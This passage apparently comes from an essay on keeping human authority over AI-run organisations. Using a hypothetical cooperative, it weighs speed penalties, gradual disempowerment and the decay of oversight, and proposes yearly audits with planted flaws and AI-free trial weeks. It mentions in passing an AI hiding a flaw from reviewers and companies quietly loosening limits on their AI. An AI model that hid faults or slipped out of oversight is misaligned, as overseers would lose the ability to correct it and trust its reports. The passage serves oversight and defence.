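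Faster work does not always lead to more finished products. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) combined records of more than 100,000 developers with data on their use of AI tools, and matched each person who adopted a tool with a similar developer from a year earlier. Using all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, was associated with 17.3 times as many lines of code and 2.8 times as many commits (small, saved batches of changes). But developers worked on only 1.5 times as many projects and released 1.3 times as much software.

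Developers may adopt a tool just before a busy period, which would inflate these figures. To check, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on two tools that did not use AI. One had no lasting effect on commits, and the other raised them by 23%, far less than AI agents did.

They attribute the shrinking gains to human steps later in the process. The relevant measure is the elasticity of substitution, which describes how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of another. Their estimate is 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor substitute for human effort. In a simple version of the model that gives machine work M and human work H equal weight, output is

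(½M⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If both start at 1, doubling machine work (M) raises output by 21%. Multiplying M by ten raises output by 26%, and even an infinite amount of machine work would raise it by no more than 26%.

A rival could escape this limit by replacing the human steps as well, but Demirer and colleagues did not observe any company that had done so. Their figures measure how much human steps hold back today's developers, not how much a company would gain by removing people. New apps became more common in most of the marketplaces Demirer and colleagues studied, but total use of new apps did not increase. If customers have no time for more software, even a company that removed the human steps would gain little by producing it faster.

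None of these studies shows a hundredfold speed-up from start to finish. The company in He and colleagues' study was aiming for a twofold speed-up, at which five reserved days out of 100 would make the cooperative only 5% slower. The calculated penalty becomes large only if execution comes to take almost no time, though AI has continued to improve since the data in these studies ended.

### From software to towns and states

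Software is the field AI has changed most, so it is a good place to see what happens when execution speeds up and people do not. It supports the fairly general expectations that human steps will take up a growing share of the time and that organisations under pressure will be tempted to make those steps less thorough.

Software development is a poor guide to how far a town or state would fall behind if it reserved some choices for people. Programmers can usually withdraw a bad change within minutes, but a state can't do that after closing a hospital or starting a war. Software also involves almost no physical work. Suppose a road project takes 100 days, with 40 spent moving earth and letting concrete set, 5 spent on reserved choices, and 55 spent on work that AI can do a hundred times faster. A town where people make the reserved choices needs 45.55 days, and a town that hands those choices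 to AI as well needs 40.6. The first town takes 12% longer. If AI could also speed up the physical work a hundredfold, the first town would take almost six times as long as the second.

Older institutions may gain less from AI in any case. At the company He and colleagues studied, adopting AI raised output by about 44% in code collections created since 2022. The estimated gain in older collections was 12%, too small to distinguish from chance. The newer code also used more modern technology, so age may not be the cause. But a town with century-old water pipes and overlapping laws may be more like the older code.

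Pull request data also cannot measure what a community gains from deciding together. Villagers who helped choose a power line's route may be less likely to sue or to block the diggers. If so, some human decisions save time later, and counting only the hours spent in meetings overstates the penalty. But consultation could also add delays later by giving opponents time to organise. To settle this, a study would have to compare similar towns that reserved different decisions for people, and follow them until the roads and power lines were finished.

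### Can human-governed groups compete?

The pseudonymous writer Gwern argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that agent AIs, which act by themselves, would outcompete tool AIs, which give advice that people review and act on. Gwern gave two reasons. First, people slow tools down. If a human overseer accounts for half the time a trading program takes to make a decision, the program can never become more than twice as fast, however much it improves. Second, agents would become more intelligent because they can choose which data to learn from and which experiments to run.

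Gwern's example from chess shows people losing their role step by step. When grandmasters first teamed up with chess programs, they chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, human players mainly picked among moves the program suggested. From about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, and people's contribution shrank to preparing opening moves.

Gwern's prediction that people would choose agents has held up well. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that its automatic check, already the default for many users of its coding tool, would become the default in most of its apps. But partial delegation already uses agents for execution, so this prediction supports the design as much as it threatens it. The remaining threat comes from the five days of choices reserved for people. In chess, everyone agrees on what winning means, so people have no ends to set.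 Gwern also assumes that people want results, such as arriving somewhere without having to drive. That is false of choices with process value, but the rival can profit from its speed without sharing those values. Gwern allows that law and the fear of disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, "but the pressure will always be there".

In a talk in July 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith granted that human labour will eventually be uncompetitive at almost everything. But he argued that AI systems could do all the competing on behalf of human values. Workers can serve someone else's values, as a guard does when parents hire him to protect their children. The harder problem, for Carlsmith, is that some values, such as a refusal to lie, put whoever acts on them at a competitive disadvantage, even if people can get an AI to pursue them perfectly.

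Process value, the value people place on making choices themselves, is hard to fit into this division between human and machine work. Members who want to decide their own tariffs cannot delegate those decisions to a machine, so they keep a small amount of human labour even though it is uncompetitive.

Carlsmith also separates two kinds of harmful competition. In an arms race, both sides would rather spend less, so an agreement can help both. His other example is "locust-like" agents that just want to consume resources as fast as possible. They have no reason to accept a slower pace, so others can only prevent them from arising or growing. He thinks the best futures probably require some such prevention, but warns that the necessary control could become tyrannical or halt progress. He also doubts that competitors form a single ranking, since a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses on land.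 A human-governed group might likewise survive in some settings and not in others.

Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, has argued for building such settings. Tang would start with communities that already combine capable people with limited AI systems, and keep them ahead in technologies that make defence easier than attack. If defence has the advantage, a community can survive without growing as fast as its neighbours. Larger players would then adopt the communities' rules and enforce them against outsiders. Tang also expects steerable AI to earn better returns, because uncontrolled systems impose costs that businesses dislike.

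In a published conversation with Tang, the AI safety advocate plex objected that companies earn more the less they restrict their AI, so money and influence flow towards the least restricted systems. In plex's view, each loosening of limits looks harmless and is easier for a company to hide than for its competitors to detect. Tang's case therefore depends heavily on defence being cheap. If the cooperative can protect its network for 2% of its income, it can coexist with a larger rival, but if protection costs grow with the rival's size, the growth gap will eventually become a security problem.

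Christiano answers that a majority can stop a minority instead of matching its strategy. His symmetry argument shows what people could keep by copying an unaligned AI. If they control 99% of resources, they can do better by agreeing to shut it down. If their resources grow 27% a year and a rival's grow 30%, a rival that starts with 1% would need about 197 years to catch up, so the majority would have a long time to act.

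This helps a coalition more than it helps a single group. The cooperative is no larger than its rival and cannot shut it down. A hundred human-governed towns might be able to deny customers, land or computing capacity to the rival, but each would prefer that the others bear the burden. The towns would also need to agree on what counts as a threat, and a coalition strong enough to stop a dangerous rival could also use its power against a harmless one.

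### Rules that bind every rival

The cooperative loses business because it waits for people to decide and its rival doesn't. If the law made both companies give people five days to decide on new delivery districts, both would need 5.95 days and the competitive penalty would disappear. The delay would remain, and customers would bear some of the burden.

Two human-governed groups may both want such a rule. Suppose there are two cooperatives, and the members of each value their reserved choices at 2 million euros a year. If one cooperative drops those choices while the other keeps them, it takes 3 million euros of business from the other. The table gives the yearly gain or loss for one cooperative, in millions of euros.

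| | The other keeps its reserved choices | The other drops them |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps its own | 2 | −1 |
| Drops its own | 3 | 0 |

Each does better by dropping its reserved choices, whatever the other does, so both end up with 0. A binding rule would give both 2. This resembles Carlsmith's arms race. A company whose owners don't value making decisions would gain 3 million euros by staying outside the rule while the cooperative kept its choices. Such a company has no reason to agree, so a legislature or a large enough coalition of customers would have to impose the rule.

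Some rules remove the advantage of speed without requiring anyone to inspect how a company makes decisions. If a regional grid operator opens all bids on the first Monday of the month, a bid prepared in an hour has no advantage over one prepared in a week. Inspectors only have to check when the operator opened the bids. This works when a contest can be scheduled, but not when companies must respond to a storm or a cyberattack.

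Other rules can spread the cost of the ends people choose. For example, a levy on both suppliers could pay for service to the remote valleys, so that the cooperative no longer bears the 900,000 euros alone. The rest of the region would have to agree that those valleys deserve the service.

A rule that people must make certain decisions is much harder to check. Inspectors would need a list of the decisions it covers, secure records of what people saw and when they decided, and logs showing whether the AI began work before they had decided. They would also have to search for decisions that a company had relabelled as routine. A signature would prove little, because it doesn't show how much thought went into the approval. At the company that He and colleagues studied, about half of all pull requests received a human approval with no comment.

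Competitors would also try to comply as cheaply as possible. As plex told Tang, a rule that every powerful AI must look after people would result in the cheapest arrangement that satisfied the wording. A rule requiring a human decision might similarly lead competitors to hire badly paid staff just to press "approve". Inspectors could interview these staff about recent cases and check whether they had the time and the power to refuse.

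Penalties have to account for violations that inspectors miss. If cheating is worth 3 million euros a year and inspectors catch a cheat in one year out of five, the fine has to exceed 15 million euros to remove the incentive. A company that expects to dominate the market before anyone fines it may cheat anyway, so inspectors may also need the power to stop its operations.

A rule that leaves some rivals out only slows the problem down. Suppose foreign firms outside the rule hold 20% of the market and grow 30% a year, while firms under the rule grow 27% a year. After 50 years, the foreign firms hold 45% of the market. The country could require every supplier that sells there to follow the rule, but its inspectors would then need access to records abroad. States have not agreed on binding limits even for autonomous weapons.

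Tang cites the phase-out of Freon and other chemicals that damage the ozone layer as an example of successful restraint. plex replied that reasonably good substitutes existed, that the change cost little, and that nobody has held back a technology of comparable economic and strategic importance to AI. Tang answered that governments set the deadline before the substitutes were ready at scale, and that the deadline pushed companies to develop them. Partial delegation might make a similar rule less of a burden, because companies could comply and still keep most of AI's speed. If people keep five days of a project that would take 100 days without AI, the company loses little time when AI only doubles the pace of work. At a thousandfold speed-up, a company that broke the rule could work 51 times as fast as one that kept it, and inspectors would have far less time to catch it.

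## How retained authority weakens over the years, and how to check for it

Even if the cooperative stays competitive, its council can lose control without giving up any formal power. In the first year, the councillors argue with the AI's plans because several of them used to do the work. Fifteen years later, they have the same votes but may only be confirming what the AI has already arranged.

Authority can weaken in four steps. First, the councillors stop understanding operations, and then they lose the skill to judge them. Next, the cooperative depends so heavily on the AI that refusing a proposal becomes too disruptive. Finally, people drop choices from the reserved list, usually in an emergency and one at a time.

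### Losing understanding and skill

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) sums up the first two steps as "oversight degrades the overseer". An AI agent produces plans and results faster than anyone can read them, so its supervisors take shortcuts. In a study that the paper cites and Passi co-wrote, experienced software developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. They also grew distant from the code, which made even simple faults hard to find and fix.

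The same could happen to the cooperative. A councillor who once drove the upper valley knows that the road floods in April. Her successor, who has only read the AI's summaries, has the same vote on a new depot but won't notice if the plan ignores the flooding.

Skill fades for a related reason. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called an irony of automation. Machines take over the routine work that kept people in practice and leave them the rare, difficult cases.

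Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied doctors in Poland who had started using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. Before the doctors began using AI, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of examinations. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload may explain part of the drop.

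Other evidence is weaker. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with an AI, but they call it initial evidence, and writing an essay is a different task from supervising a power grid. None of these studies followed a group of overseers for years. Practice with an AI can also improve some kinds of supervision, since experienced users of Claude Code interrupt it more often than beginners do. A council would plausibly lose skill, but nobody knows how fast.

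Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, whereas an agent asks them to authorise actions in a plan that is already running. They add that training an AI on tired reviewers' approvals could make its reports easier to skim, which would leave the next reviewer with less information to judge by.

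### Depending on the AI

The third step concerns what happens if the council says no. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. A state needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, who can refuse to cooperate. States that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. If AI did most of the work, elections could continue while politicians relied on AI to advise them on which laws to pass, how to write them and how to interpret existing ones.

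The cooperative's members have similar leverage while they drive its lorries and plan its routes, but once machines do that work, they have only their votes. Kulveit and colleagues also expect organisations to stop training people for work that AI may soon take over, which makes it more necessary to hand that work to AI.

Suppose the AI proposes a fuel plan with a flaw that would cost members 50,000 euros. In the first year, the cooperative's own planners can draw up another plan for 10,000 euros, so the council refuses. Ten years later, the planners have gone, and an outside firm would charge 80,000 euros for an emergency replacement plan. Accepting the flawed plan is now cheaper, even though the council still has the same right to refuse it.

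### Dropping one choice at a time

Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that keep strict human oversight to fall behind those that hand control to AI, possibly until they can no longer compete. Groups under this pressure would probably give up control gradually, and few would abolish it in one vote. For example, the rival enters two valleys in a single week, and the council lets the AI choose new delivery districts until the summer. The AI chooses well. By autumn, the councillor who used to handle districts has retired, and taking the choice back would cost 60,000 euros a year in lost business. The members value making the choice themselves at only 20,000, so they leave it with the AI.

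That decision is reasonable by itself. But if the reserved list has 40 entries and loses two a year in this way, half of them will be gone after ten years, without anyone having asked the members whether they want a cooperative that makes half as many choices. Emergencies provide reasons to shorten the list but almost never to lengthen it. The council also gets less practice as the list shrinks, so it gets worse at making the choices that remain.

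### When a company year lasts a week

*Control Inversion*, by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, includes a thought experiment about people commanding something much faster than they are. A chief executive experiences time at one-fiftieth of the rate of her growing company, so a company year passes in 7.3 of her days. If she took five weeks to decide about a depot, as the cooperative's council did, almost five years would pass for the company. In that time it might have built the depot, outgrown it and sold it.

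According to the essay, meaningful control requires people to be able to understand a system, change its goals, set limits on it, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. The executive may keep the formal right to do all of these, but overriding a decision is useless if the company has spent two years building on it.

In an earlier version of the story, from Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023), a company runs a hundred times faster than its executive. Aguirre grants that executives of ordinary companies can't follow everything either, but says they can grasp the big picture and make decisions. He also describes how the same result could come about without orders arriving late. The AI gives its boss good advice "over and over again", and eventually her role may come down to clicking on "yes, go ahead".

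Aguirre writes about superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, and the factor of 50 is an illustration, not a forecast. The cooperative can also make its AI wait at every reserved choice. This slows the work, but the depot is still unbuilt when the council decides. Waiting doesn't help with the work delegated between those choices. In one calendar week, a company running at 50 times human speed could sign a year's worth of small contracts, which together might determine where the next depot has to go.

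### Which steps remain if the AI is aligned

The executive summary of *Keep the Future Human* says that many of the risks it describes would remain even if AI reliably did what people wanted. Aguirre illustrates this with a loyal AI whose creator is a potted fern. The fern has left notes but can answer only one question a week, so the AI has to make many judgement calls by itself.

In the cooperative, the first two steps don't require any fault in the AI. Councillors lose touch with work they no longer do, and a more reliable AI gives them less reason to keep up. The fourth step also requires no fault in the AI, because the pressure comes from the rival and people shorten the list themselves. Similarly, Kulveit and colleagues think whole societies can drift away from human interests even while each AI follows its instructions.

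The third step depends partly on what people ask for. If members told an aligned AI to keep them able to run essential services, it would keep the training workshop open, which would take resources that the rival does not spend.

Alignment removes some dangers. An aligned AI would not hide a flaw even if it knew nobody would look, and it could warn the council that its reviews were getting careless. The members would probably still get cheap power and reliable deliveries, but they would lose the process value.

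### Reasons to expect people to stay in charge

People already use software that outperforms them at many things, and it has not generally disempowered them. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* (2024) lists this as the key counter-argument to the worry that decisions will pass to whichever system makes them best. For example, drivers still choose their destination when they use a navigation program that finds better routes than most of them could.

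The driver keeps control because she notices when the program has taken her to the wrong place, and she can still get home if it fails. The cooperative's delivery routes are much the same. A tariff is different because members may take years to notice that it has become unfair, and the AI may have written the only report on it. Another difference is that past software did narrow tasks, whereas the cooperative's AI both proposes plans and carries them out.

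A writer at Understanding AI expects AI to make tactical decisions on the battlefield while generals or other people keep the strategic ones. The writer adds that people can often give better feedback once they see a concrete proposal. For example, a chief executive might look at a factory blueprint and realise what she forgot to ask for. A reader objected that this assumes AI will never be better than those people at strategy. That objection does not apply to choices that members reserve because they value the process of deciding. But the executive can spot what is missing from a blueprint only if she still knows what a factory needs.

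In *Why do we need social singularity*, Jedlička (2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues on different grounds. In scenarios like theirs, he objects, every feedback loop makes matters worse and society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He argues that history involves more conflict, because people interpret a new technology, organise against it and sometimes reverse course. They may do so merely because they expect the technology to arrive, so a warning about disempowerment might help to prevent it.

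Kulveit and colleagues do ask why people would not notice and coordinate. They answer that companies profiting from AI would use their money to influence the state and public opinion, which people would need in order to resist. Neither side has measured how strong the opposition would be. Jedlička's argument is a good reason to doubt that the loss of authority is inevitable, but opposition has to come while refusal is still practical. If members vote against the AI after the last human planner has retired, they may have nobody to do the work.

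### Why some unused powers survive

British monarchs can still refuse to approve a bill passed by Parliament. Queen Anne was the last to do so, in March 1708, when her ministers advised her to reject a bill to arm a Scottish militia. Monarchs came to depend on Parliament for money and on ministers who could command a majority in the House of Commons. A monarch who blocked a bill against ministers' wishes might have seen them resign, with nobody else able to govern, so using the right became too risky. Most people count that as a gain for democracy because the power passed to an elected body, whereas the cooperative's members would be losing theirs to a machine.

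Shareholders lost influence even though they still elected the directors. In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means classified 44% of the 200 largest American companies outside finance as controlled by their managers. Most shareholders owned too little to make studying the company worthwhile, and managers ran the system through which absent shareholders voted.

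Other powers have stayed real despite little or no use. In November 1975, Australia's governor-general, who represents the same Crown, dismissed the prime minister, Gough Whitlam, though no governor-general had dismissed a prime minister before. The upper house had been holding up the government's budget, and the leader of the opposition was ready to take office the same day. In Switzerland, 50,000 citizens can force a national vote on most new federal laws by signing a petition within 100 days. Most laws go unchallenged, but voters have rejected many of the challenged ones, which usually leaves the old law in force.

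Shareholders have also recovered some of their power. In 2021, a small fund called Engine No. 1, which held about 0.02% of ExxonMobil's shares, won three seats on the company's board. It nominated candidates with experience in energy and persuaded much larger funds to vote for them.

In each case where the power worked, people could live with the result of using it because they had another prime minister, the old law or a set of qualified candidates to fall back on. The Swiss petitioners and Engine No. 1 also didn't need permission from those they challenged, and had their own reasons to look for faults. Frequent use doesn't explain why some powers worked and others didn't, because no one had used the Australian power to remove a prime minister before. These few cases were picked with hindsight, so they suggest what to look for but don't prove it. For the cooperative, they suggest measuring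 whether the council could still refuse, as well as how often it does.

### A yearly check

Once a year, three members who don't sit on the council could run a check with an outside auditor. The AI can supply records, but someone else should choose the samples and verify them. The thresholds below are illustrative, and the cooperative should set its own from its first year, while people still know the work.

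| Measure | Illustrative warning sign | What it can miss | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals refused or amended | Fewer than 5% of those the council considers | A good AI also gets few refusals, and trivial amendments raise the figure | Ask former staff to judge 20 approved proposals without knowing the outcome |
| Proposals begun by members | Fewer than one agenda item in five, or none adopted all year | Members may be passing on ideas from an AI | Pay an engineer to help members draft |
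| Time per decision | A third less than in the first year, with approvals no lower | An open file is not always a file someone is reading | Send the council fewer cases and rotate reviewers |
| Deliberately flawed proposals caught | Fewer than 14 out of 20 | Kinds of error nobody thought to plant | Retrain reviewers and recheck recent approvals |
| A week without the AI | Fewer than 70% of deliveries on time, or staff have to call the AI back | A planned week is easier than a crisis | Train staff, hold more spare parts and repeat the trial within six months |
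| Reserved choices dropped | More than one a year, or any without a members' vote | Choices that stay on the list under a narrower definition | Restore the choice until members vote on it |

Mitchell and colleagues recommend several of these measures for people who supervise AI agents. They treat it as a warning if review times fall while approval rates stay the same, or if reviews take no longer as the work becomes more complex. A fall in disagreement may mean that the AI has improved, or that people have stopped resisting it.

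The planted flaws help to tell these apart. Airports do something similar when they project images of weapons into luggage X-rays to see whether screeners notice. The cooperative's auditor might insert a depot plan that omits the heating, or a tariff that breaks the members' own rule on fairness. The second kind of flaw matters more because it tests whether councillors still recognise a bad choice of ends. The auditor must withdraw each planted proposal before anyone acts on it.

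Twenty flaws a year are enough to detect a large decline, but not a small one. If the council catches 80% of such flaws on average, it will catch fewer than 14 about 9% of the time by chance. If it catches only half on average, it will catch 14 or more about 6% of the time. After a single narrow failure, the test should therefore be repeated before anything expensive is changed.

The week without the AI measures dependence, which the other figures don't. Running the whole cooperative by hand would take 150 planners it no longer has. Instead, 15 drivers, duty officers and retired planners could plan a tenth of the service by hand. This would cost about 14,400 euros in pay for the week, plus the cost of their mistakes. The AI should stay on standby for hospitals and homes with medical equipment. The auditor should announce the date only a few days ahead, so that neither the AI nor the staff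 can prepare by filling every warehouse.

An auditor who counts the reserved choices should also read them. "Closing a depot" could stay on the list for years while the AI cuts one depot's opening hours to a single morning a week. The auditor should compare the list with what the AI did, and ask members whether the AI made any choice they thought was theirs.

Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers may use the data to judge performance. They also warn that a measure can stop working once it becomes a target. A council that knows about the 5% threshold could reach it by correcting commas. The cooperative could publish results for the whole council without naming individuals, and have the auditor exclude amendments from the count if they don't change the substance.

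### Reading the results and acting on them

The measures are more informative together than separately. Suppose two councils each refuse or amend only 2% of proposals. The first catches 17 of the 20 planted flaws and gets 85% of deliveries out on time without the AI. It probably has a good AI and could still overrule it. The second catches six of the flaws and gets only 40% of deliveries out on time, so its approvals are almost no evidence of whether the proposals were good.

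If reviewers miss too many flaws, the council can have them write down their own view before they see the AI's recommendation, as councillors already do with options for the agenda. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this and also suggest that people regularly do the underlying work without AI. A councillor might plan one delivery round a month or spend a day with a repair crew. Both measures take time, and people may dislike them. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge early evidence that users prefer systems that let them rely on the AI too much.

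Responding to a failed trial week takes money more than attention. If restoring the ability to run essential services costs 300,000 euros a year, the members have to decide whether their power to refuse is worth that much. They might keep the skills to run electricity manually but depend on AI for deliveries, where a bad month does less harm.

An emergency can still justify giving the AI a reserved choice temporarily. The council could set a limit of 90 days, after which the choice returns to people automatically. Giving it up permanently would require a vote of all members. In the delivery districts example, the council would have had to take the choice back in June, while the councillor who understood it was still there.

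If the council fails the same measure two years in a row, it should tell the members which choices it no longer really makes. The members can then pay for more reviewers, slow the AI down in that area, or openly hand those choices over. The council will be tempted to lower the threshold instead, so only the members should be able to change it, and never during an emergency.
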